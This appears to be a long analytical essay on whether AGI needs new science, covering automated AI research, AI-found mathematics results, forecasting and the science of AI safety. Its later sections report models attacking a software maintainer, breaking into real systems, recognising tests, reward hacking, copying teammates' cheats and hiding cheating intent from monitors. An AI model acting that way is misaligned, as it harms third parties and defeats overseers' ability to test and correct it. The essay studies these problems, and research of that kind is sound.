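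Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The newest models reach the expert's result much sooner than their predecessors did, but their lead over the expert at the end of the 40 hours is growing far more slowly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 submissions by originality. A submission was "tuned" if it followed a known recipe, "composed" if it combined known parts, "modified" if it changed the structure of a part, and "invented" if some part had no precedent in the literature. None of the submissions counted as invented, and a search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found no inventions either.

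The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that AI lacks new ideas. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not reward it. Clark's comparison to Lego seems to fit research on this scale, whether people or machines do it.

The models were still worse than the strongest human researchers at checking whether an improvement was real or due to chance. Those researchers began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

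The tasks also came with a fast and accurate score, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because the experts in the baseline could see their scores. The experiment also did not require any person or model to choose which problem was worth working on.

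### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on something closer to a whole research project. They gave it the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a model for tables has changed in character. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work.

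The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their literature surveys impressed the graders, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas.

The agents struggled once those hypotheses ran into difficulty. They tested them on small samples, often synthetic or hand-picked, dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours, and wrote up what was left as negative results. In one run the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Its AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human graders later found, and it responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, the failures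 were much the same, though this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. The core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Forecasts collected from their collaborators beforehand suggest that the result was not predetermined. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30 per cent chance of at least a weak acceptance, and nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck in engineering errors, but they did not.

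Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas of the natural sciences, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. They labelled the steps in the agents' written reasoning as hypotheses, tests, evidence or changes of belief. In 68 per cent of these records, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. It revised a belief in response to a contradictory result in only 26 per cent, and tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in 7 per cent. Agents reasoned in the same way whether they had to follow a procedure or find a hidden cause, but did reasonably well only at following procedures.

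The models in that study were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all well behind today's models. A model's written reasoning may also omit some of what determined its answer. But the newer agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made a related mistake when they gave up good hypotheses after weak experiments, and Fable 5.1 made another when it failed to repeat its runs. These mistakes seem to be fading more slowly than the engineering errors did.

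### The n log n bound

Some of the best evidence about whether AI can have new ideas comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science in the autumn of 2026. One result is especially relevant because it reopened a subject that most experts considered finished.

The method of multiplication taught in school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, because every digit of one meets every digit of the other. Mathematicians believed for millennia that this was the fastest way, until a 23-year-old student beat it in 1960, as Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. The student, Anatoly Karatsuba, split each number into two halves. With B as the place value of the split,

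(aB + b)(cB + d) = acB² + (ad + bc)B + bd

This takes only three smaller multiplications instead of four, because ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. Applying the same trick repeatedly to the smaller multiplications reduces the work to about n^1.585.

Later multiplication methods use the fast Fourier transform, or FFT. Vitalik (2026) works through 1234 × 5678 in *What AI math is like*. The products of digits that belong in each column add up to 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these sums into 7,006,652. The Fourier transform converts each number's digits into a new list. Multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and converting the result back gives the column sums. The FFT does each conversion of N values in about N log N steps, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps.

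Almost everyone thought that this was the end of the road. Then in October 2026 OpenAI published algorithms, found by its models, that go below n log n for both the Fourier transform and multiplication. For multiplication the new bound is

n(log n)^(1−ε)

for some small positive ε. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, wrote that most of the other surprising results in the release "were at least supposed to be true. This one was not."

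The gain has no practical use so far. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) calls the new transform faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense". Even if ε were as large as 0.1, multiplying numbers a billion bits long would take only about 29 per cent fewer steps, and the new method's fixed overheads would outweigh that saving. Vitalik describes most of the AI-found algorithms as "galactic", meaning that they outperform existing ones only on inputs too large ever to occur.

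On 24 November OpenAI settled the question for the Fourier transform in the standard theoretical model, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two values already available. The smallest possible number of steps is about

N√(log N)

up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm, according to Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. A computer has checked the proof. For a million values the logarithm, to base 2, is about 20 and its square root about 4.5.

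Experts made the opposite mistake about matrix multiplication, where they missed a limit on speed rather than believing in one that didn't exist. The textbook method for multiplying two N-by-N tables of numbers takes about N³ steps, and a long-standing conjecture held that better methods would approach N², roughly the time needed to write the tables down. OpenAI's answer is that the limit is N^(9/4), as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

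A proof that a method can't be improved is stronger evidence that a subject is finished than a long failure to improve it. Before October, the main evidence that the Fourier transform requires on the order of n log n steps was that researchers had tried for decades to find a faster method and failed. There is now a proof that no method can do better in that model of computation, much as Carnot proved a limit for heat engines. Nobody has such a proof for any method of training AI, so confidence that the transformer is close to the best possible design still rests on the failure to find a better one.

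### What kind of ideas these were

An idea that overturns what specialists believe is hard to describe as mere recombination, and Harvey credits the model with "brilliant ideas". People had posed the problems, however, and Harvey limits his claim that the model can outdo any human to the part of mathematical research that consists of solving hard problems.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how two other results came about. In August an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was then open and says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas, directed about sixty subordinate agents, and proved that more than 66 per cent of these zeros lie on the line. The previous record was about 42 per cent. In September about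 ten thousand OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Two mathematicians using commercial AI agents had just proved similar results for related equations by extending an existing human research programme.

In both cases, the systems made many attempts and rigorously checked the promising ones. This was trial and error on a scale no human department could manage, and it found things that human trial and error had missed for decades. That makes it harder to say what "ordinary" means in the routine reading.

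Companies publish the problems their models solve, so the reported successes are also a selected sample. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fixed the list of problems in advance. It gave seven models 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, with up to 12 hours per problem and no internet access. Four AI judges reviewed every answer. GPT-6 Astra solved 14 per cent on average, with the judges' individual counts ranging from 9 to 15 problems. The other models solved between 2 and 7 per cent.

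Astra's complete solutions often began with a better way of posing the problem. One problem was whether an estimate by the chemist Linus Pauling becomes exact as each point in a network gains more connections, whatever the size of the network. Other models proved special cases or reduced the question to a step they could not prove. Astra found a bound that did not depend on the network's size, and all four judges accepted it. Such reformulations are a large part of what people mean by an idea in mathematics. A solve rate of 14 per cent on problems that specialists had left open is impressive, but the best model tested still failed to solve most of them, even though they were well posed.

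### From proofs to training runs

Proofs are unusually easy to check, and a wrong idea wastes only the computation spent on it. OpenAI had its fluid-flow proof written out and checked in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, in 17 hours. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that models can train themselves where answers are checkable, as in programming and mathematics, but get worse where they are not. Systems that reward themselves learn to get high scores from their own judges without giving better answers.

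AI research lies somewhere between the two. Prediction error on fresh text is a reliable measure that a machine can compute by itself. But developers can determine whether a new design helps a frontier model only by training one, and no developer can do that 600 times. Tests on small models take less compute, but they would have underestimated the transformer.

Good judgment could replace some of the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess that the score won't change and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90 per cent of that gap around the end of 2030. That would help a great deal, but these experiments were small, and predicting what a design will do at ten thousand times the scale is a different problem.

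There is less direct evidence of self-improvement than the number of papers suggests. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that call their systems recursively self-improving. Sixty per cent tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in selecting it. Only 22 per cent checked the results of two or more complete reruns, so many of the reported gains could have been due to chance. Twenty-six studies claimed that the system had become better at making improvements, which is the recursive part, but only four compared the earlier and later versions from the same starting point with the same budget. Some recent studies use stricter standards. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), for example, requires repeated gains under a fixed budget, tests on unused tasks, and a comparison with a human-developed agent.

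### Optimising the benchmark

Even well-run automated research might improve the wrong thing. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that models become good at what they get to practise, and that AI companies have no practice material for most of what people do. The internet is full of finished code, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Training on these is like learning chess from the commentary without the games. On this argument, automated researchers sealed in a data centre would raise benchmark scores without raising ability outside the laboratory. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

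Reed answers the obvious replies. Learning more from less data doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. A simulation of a market would have to contain preferences that people reveal only when they buy and sell. A researcher trying to invent a better method of continual learning needs real and varied problems to tell a good method from a bad one. He also warns that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-Bench solutions that automatic graders accept. If so, the 93.9 per cent in Clark's list overstates how much usable software the models write.

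The best reply is that the laboratories are in contact with the outside world, since they sell their models to people who use them on real problems every day. Reed himself expects this kind of deployment to lead to superintelligence eventually, but he disputes that it could happen quickly and in private. Some targets are also hard to game. A proof checked by a computer is valid, and a training method that reaches the same error with half the computation is a real gain in efficiency.

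The objection is also weaker against Clark's forecast than against the hopes based on it. AI research is mostly code and measurements, so it is one of the few jobs with plentiful practice material. A model could learn to build its successor and still be no closer to running a hospital. That would be a serious gap for someone who defines AGI as the ability to do most intellectual work, and Reed gives good reasons to think that more research inside the data centre would not close it.

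### How long a new paradigm might take

If Clark's date passes and the field does need a new paradigm, AGI could still be closer than many people would assume. Scott Alexander argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* by applying Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old and modern deep learning sixteen, so the rule gives a median wait of nine years for another advance as big as the transformer and sixteen for one as big as deep learning. It gives a 25 per cent chance of the first arriving within three years, and the same chance of the second arriving within five.

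The figures follow from one assumption. Let a paradigm reign for L years in all, and suppose that we happen to look at it at a random moment, after a years. The share of its reign that has passed, a/L, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The remaining wait T is longer than t if L is greater than a + t, which is the same as saying that a/L is less than a/(a + t). The probability of this is

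P(T > t) = a/(a + t)

Setting the probability of a wait longer than t to one half gives the median, t = a. Setting it to three quarters gives t = a/3, the time by which there is a 25 per cent chance that the wait is over.

| Chance that the advance has arrived | As big as the transformer (a = 9) | As big as deep learning (a = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
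| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Anyone who accepts the table's 25 per cent chance of a new transformer within three years must also accept its 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years for one.

The early figures don't depend much on Lindy's law. If such advances arrived at random, at a constant average rate of one every nine years, there would be a 25 per cent chance of one within 2.6 years and a 50 per cent chance within 6.2 years. The probability of a long wait does depend on the law, because at that constant rate the chance of waiting more than 27 years falls to 5 per cent.

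The assumption that we are observing the current paradigm at a random moment is harder to defend. People are asking about the next paradigm now because the current one is booming, and a boom may be an unusual time in a paradigm's life. The choice of milestones matters too. Alexander's list puts the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the same rule in 1976 would have got a median wait of nine years, but the actual wait was 34. The formula gives a 21 per cent chance of a wait that long, so the case doesn't refute it, but it does show that the wait can be much longer than the median.

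The formula also doesn't show whether the next big advance will be the one AGI needs. LeCun, for example, thinks several concepts are missing. If AGI needs two discoveries and the second builds on the first, the wait will be longer than the table shows.

Astral Codex Ten offers two reasons to expect a shorter wait. First, the number of AI researchers has grown enormously, and AI will soon add to it. Second, the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up, whereas today's laboratories could give a promising idea enormous computing power at once. Alexander even expects that if scaling stalls, the laboratories will need only a few months to try the proposals they already have. That seems too optimistic, because researchers have been proposing fixes for forgetting in neural networks for decades and none has become the accepted solution.

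The argument shows that needing a new paradigm is compatible with AGI in the early 2030s, so a critic who expects a long delay has to give some further reason. But it doesn't establish which half of the table describes our situation.

### Who does the research

Automating research would not make research unnecessary. When the Atlantic Telegraph Company took Thomson onto its board, it gained someone who could work out what was wrong with its copper, but his appointment did not make the science of cables any more complete. Similarly, a laboratory that assigns ten thousand agents to look for a better way of learning is acknowledging that it has not yet found one.

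A defender can answer that known methods would still have been sufficient indirectly, because they were enough to build the AI system that found the rest. This version of the sufficiency reading is coherent, and some executives may have it in mind when they talk about AI that improves AI. But it is a claim about who will make the remaining discoveries, and it gives a developer no reason to stop looking for them.

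Automation bears more directly on the routine reading, which holds that the missing ideas are of an ordinary kind. If AI systems that only tune and combine known parts, as they did in TasteVal, build a successor that reaches AGI, that reading is correct. If they first have to find something as unexpected as a way to multiply n-digit numbers in fewer than n log n steps, it is wrong, and critics are right that something essential was missing. Optimists could still be right that the missing idea would hardly delay AGI, since the systems might find it quickly.

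If finishing the science means understanding how these systems work, AI researchers could leave it further from finished than it is today. The essay *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) observes that philosophers could treat discovery and understanding as a single practice while only people made discoveries. Machines may make discoveries that people don't understand. Harvey believes that none of OpenAI's employees know how their model works, and that most of them don't follow the mathematics it produced. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of agents a few areas of optimisation and physical science to work on, supplied no ideas, and within weeks had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could read. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and they expect reviewing the rest would take months.

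## Whether making AI safe is engineering or unsolved science

The completion claim counts reducing risk as part of the engineering that remains. That part could be false even if known methods are enough to build AGI. A company might build a system that does most intellectual work and still be unable to find out what it will do when nobody is checking.

The answer also depends on how safe the AI has to be. Keeping accidents rare enough to sell a product is much easier than providing the guarantee that Altman listed as the first remaining step.

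### The case for engineering

Other industries became safe largely by testing their products, watching them in use, reporting accidents and fixing the causes. After two British Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, simulating thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. Designers of later airliners allowed for this metal fatigue. Since the late 1960s, the risk of dying on a commercial flight has fallen by well over 90% without any revolution in the physics of flight.

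AI developers are adopting similar habits. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of attacking its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding holes in them. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company called this "a research problem" with unpredictable progress. It met the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system. Although the company judged its own success, the episode fits well with the view that safety work is routine engineering. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company to verify safety practices and report incidents, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

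AI models' behavior has improved on some measures. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that they attacked less often. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the evaluation group METR has questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but agrees that the risk is low.

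Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks that most current models are fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses a graph by Chris Olah of how difficult AI safety might be. Its levels, from easiest to hardest, are trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, the mathematical problem of P versus NP, and impossible. The completion claim implies that safety is no harder than Apollo, which took an enormous effort but no new physics.

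### Two explanations of the same incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The models were taking part in security tests with their safeguards switched off, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet.

Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, it later walked this back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and the British one to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

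An engineer can correct a network setting in an afternoon, but the alignment problems come from training and are harder to remove. When the British institute told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. Training had enabled the model to identify the harm but did not reliably prevent it from attacking.

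A defender can reply that a well-contained model is safe whatever its habits. That works for a test environment, but companies sell agents to act on the internet. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can probably succeed if safety mainly requires "operational excellence", but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that.

### Testing a model that recognises tests

Even honest testing has a statistical limit. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest p that a clean result leaves reasonably possible:

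p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be one in a thousand. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 failures a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Inspection doesn't change how a fuselage cracks, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of the 3,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 provide any evidence, and the bound rises to one in a hundred. This makes the British result harder to interpret, because the newer Claude models that attacked less also said more often that they were being tested.

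Tests provide their weakest evidence about a model's aims. A model whose training led it to follow rules generally and one whose training led it to follow them only when a check seems likely would give the same answers in every situation they detected as a test. Researchers have no accepted way to tell the two apart. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both verification and the assessment of loss-of-control risk in its agenda. Mature industries also fund verification research, so listing it there doesn't prove that it needs a fundamental discovery.

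### Rewards that teach cheating

Reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour the developer never wanted. Clark points out that developers who try hard to build good training tasks still sometimes leave cheating as the best solution, and so teach the model to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose that an honest attempt at a faulty task earns 0 points and an undetected cheat earns 1. If a checker catches a share d of the cheats, and each one caught costs c points, cheating pays on average when

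(1 − d) − dc > 0, or d < 1/(1 + c)

With a penalty of one point, the checker has to catch half of the cheats to remove the incentive to cheat, but with a penalty of nine points, catching a tenth is enough. The developer can therefore discourage cheating with an imperfect checker if all cheats are equally easy to catch. If some are harder to catch, training can still reward those.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned to cheat in training became misaligned in other ways too. Adding one line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable prevented much of this wider misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes their hypothesis that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character, and that the line broke the association. The page's annotator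 objects that rewording a prompt is not a fix. That is too harsh, since the hypothesis is specific enough to test, but the added line is meant to prevent the wider misalignment, not the cheating.

Ordinary training methods have produced other surprises of this kind. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25* describes models that passed misaligned behaviour to other models through training data made up only of number sequences. This happened only when both models started from the same initial weights. The same roundup also describes a practical success, in which researchers cut undetected cheating from 88 to 6 per cent by training models to admit in their written reasoning that they were cheating.

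### Cheating among agents

Developers usually test one model at a time, although agents increasingly work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies whether cheating spreads between agents, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code for particular test inputs and required agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that cheated typically wrote code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer it expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label for each entry.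 The software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

The main results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which ran most of the agents, come from several experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
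| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission to cheat. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that had been rejected. They also saw a working method in the record, while every honest solution failed.

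Vaid then planted one cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Without warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12 per cent.

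Cheating carried over to new problems in some conditions but not others. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the difference almost disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

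Engineers can do a lot with these results. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and circulating warnings before that decision. In one experiment with unlabelled code, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so current methods do not inevitably lead to such cheating.

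The same study is a problem for developers who test models only individually, since models with identical weights behaved very differently in a team. It is also unclear why Claude resisted. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work. Something similar seems to have happened outside the laboratory. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that used exploits suggested by other agents, but they may have found the suggestions only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

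### What a full account of a network would provide

Much interpretability research tries to understand models' mechanisms so that researchers don't have to judge the models' aims from behavior alone. It began from the fact that, with these models, "nobody really knows how they work internally", as Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* puts it.

In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared interpreting a model to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped this would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built (quoted in testingthewaters, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). Amodei says interpretability could also let companies use AI for decisions that the law requires them to explain, help biologists learn from a model's predictions about proteins, and help us judge whether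 an AI system is sentient.

The main obstacle seemed to be superposition, the storage of more concepts than a network has neurons. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three concepts. The network can give each concept a direction, 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2)

When only the first concept is present, a later unit that detects the second computes the dot product of their directions, −1/2. A rectified linear unit turns this into zero, so the concepts don't interfere. If the first two appear together, each is detected at a strength of 1/2 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as the concepts rarely coincide, but someone who inspects a single neuron sees a mixture of concepts.

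Researchers responded by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each pattern of activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They then drew attribution graphs, which show how these entries combine to produce an answer. By July 2025, the graphs explained only a minority of prompts, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25*.

Nick Cammarata, who had helped to start this line of research, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its early evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars because it detected a V shape common to both, though the pairing had seemed random. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes another neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually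 "do it yourself", so its functions look unrelated only to someone who hasn't watched it develop.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity) have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

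Other specialists are unconvinced. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings. Cammarata also calls the essay a working hypothesis.

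The figures of 90 and 0.01 per cent probably measure different things. Knowing what activates a neuron is much easier than knowing how a million neurons together produce a decision. Small omissions may also matter. In related work, Cammarata's company, Goodfire, removed the weakest 92 per cent of a model's neuron activations, which raised its error by 2.9 per cent. By Kaplan's exponent, that increase is equivalent to training with about 40 per cent less computation. A rare dangerous behaviour could also depend on the activations that were removed.

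AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a model that fills a terabyte may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. That would rule out a complete description that people could understand, but a partial one could still be useful, just as physicists can predict a gas's pressure without following each molecule.

### Monitors without a full account

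The leading laboratories have largely stopped waiting for complete understanding. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues. Nanda later said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that ambitious attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless for studying models that behave differently in tests, and that a simple subtraction had worked.

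For the subtraction, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ mainly in the concept of interest, such as whether the situation looks like a test. If a₁ and a₂ are the resulting patterns of activity, the difference

v = a₁ − a₂

gives a rough direction for that concept. Adding a multiple of v while the model runs strengthens the concept, and subtracting it weakens the concept. Nobody needs to know how the model computes v.

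Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, but now focuses more on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going well.

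Another, more urgent reason was that developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators of the summer's incidents also needed to know what a model had been "thinking" when it acted.

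Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such translator. One copy of the model turns a pattern of activity, a, into a written description. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the pattern as â. Training reduces the reconstruction error

‖a − â‖²

so the description has to carry information about a. Nothing in this training directly requires the description to be readable or true, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on.

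The team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It helped them trace the model's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. They also found signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. The rate of these signs exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with a background rate of 4 per cent in ordinary use, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.

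These tools are good evidence for the engineering view. They caught real faults, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such methods on its deployed models, even though nobody fully understands how the models work. But Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One difficulty is that researchers often test their monitors on models they have deliberately made misaligned, and natural faults may look different.

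Developers also risk spoiling a monitor if they use it in training. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* imagines punishing a model whenever a detector finds a forbidden concept in its activity. If the concept still helps the model earn rewards, training may teach it to represent the concept in a form the detector misses. OpenAI researchers saw something similar in 2025 when they penalised signs of cheating in models' written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention.

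### The alchemy dispute

The tools work partly by trial and error, which Rahimi criticized in 2017 when he called machine learning alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemists had made real discoveries in fields such as metalworking and glassmaking. But his complaint was about safety as well as intellectual standards, since he thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

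One of his examples was batch normalisation, a popular method that rescales the numbers inside a network during training:

x̂ = (x − μ)/σ

Here μ is the average of a group of such numbers and σ measures their spread. The inventors believed the method worked by keeping each layer's inputs stable. In 2018, researchers at MIT made the inputs unstable again and found that training still went well. The method was useful even though engineers had misunderstood why it worked.

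Besides the steam engine, LeCun's examples in his reply of devices that came before their theories were the telescope and the aeroplane. He said that an excessive demand for theory had once led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than a decade. This is a strong defence of using methods that work, and it has some force for safety too, because inspections and construction rules made steam boilers much safer without a complete theory. But a model's hidden faults can go unnoticed, unlike a boiler explosion or a dead telegraph cable.

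### A theory of learning

Simon and colleagues propose replacing this alchemy with what they call learning mechanics. They see five signs that it is emerging: simple cases that researchers can solve exactly, helpful limits such as infinitely wide networks, empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and behaviour common to many systems.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows what an exact solution can explain. Let its output be abx, and let the correct output be sx, where s is the strength of the pattern it has to learn. If the weights start out equal and training proceeds in very small steps, their product u = ab changes according to

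du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning starts slowly because u is small, then speeds up, and levels off as u approaches s. From a starting value of u₀, the network is halfway there after

t = ln((s − u₀)/u₀) / 2s

With u₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 takes 0.75 units of time and one of strength 2 takes 1.32. Under suitable starting conditions, each pattern in a larger network of this simple type follows its own copy of the equation. The theory therefore predicts that a network learns strong patterns before weak ones, and that its skills can appear fairly suddenly.

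Researchers have also found regularities in realistic networks. In many experiments, the curvature of the error surface rises during training to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays near that value. This pattern is called the edge of stability. In a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance shrinks only when λ is below 2/η.

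These results make a theory of deep learning plausible, but the claim that the science is finished is still false if it means that we understand deep learning. Simon and colleagues call current understanding "primitive". They hope their theory will do for deep learning what physics does for other kinds of engineering, with interpretability playing the role of biology. They also argue that it is hard to regulate a technology we cannot clearly describe. For safety, the theory would eventually have to explain how training produces a model's aims, which is much harder than predicting the order in which a network learns patterns.

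### Errors that compound
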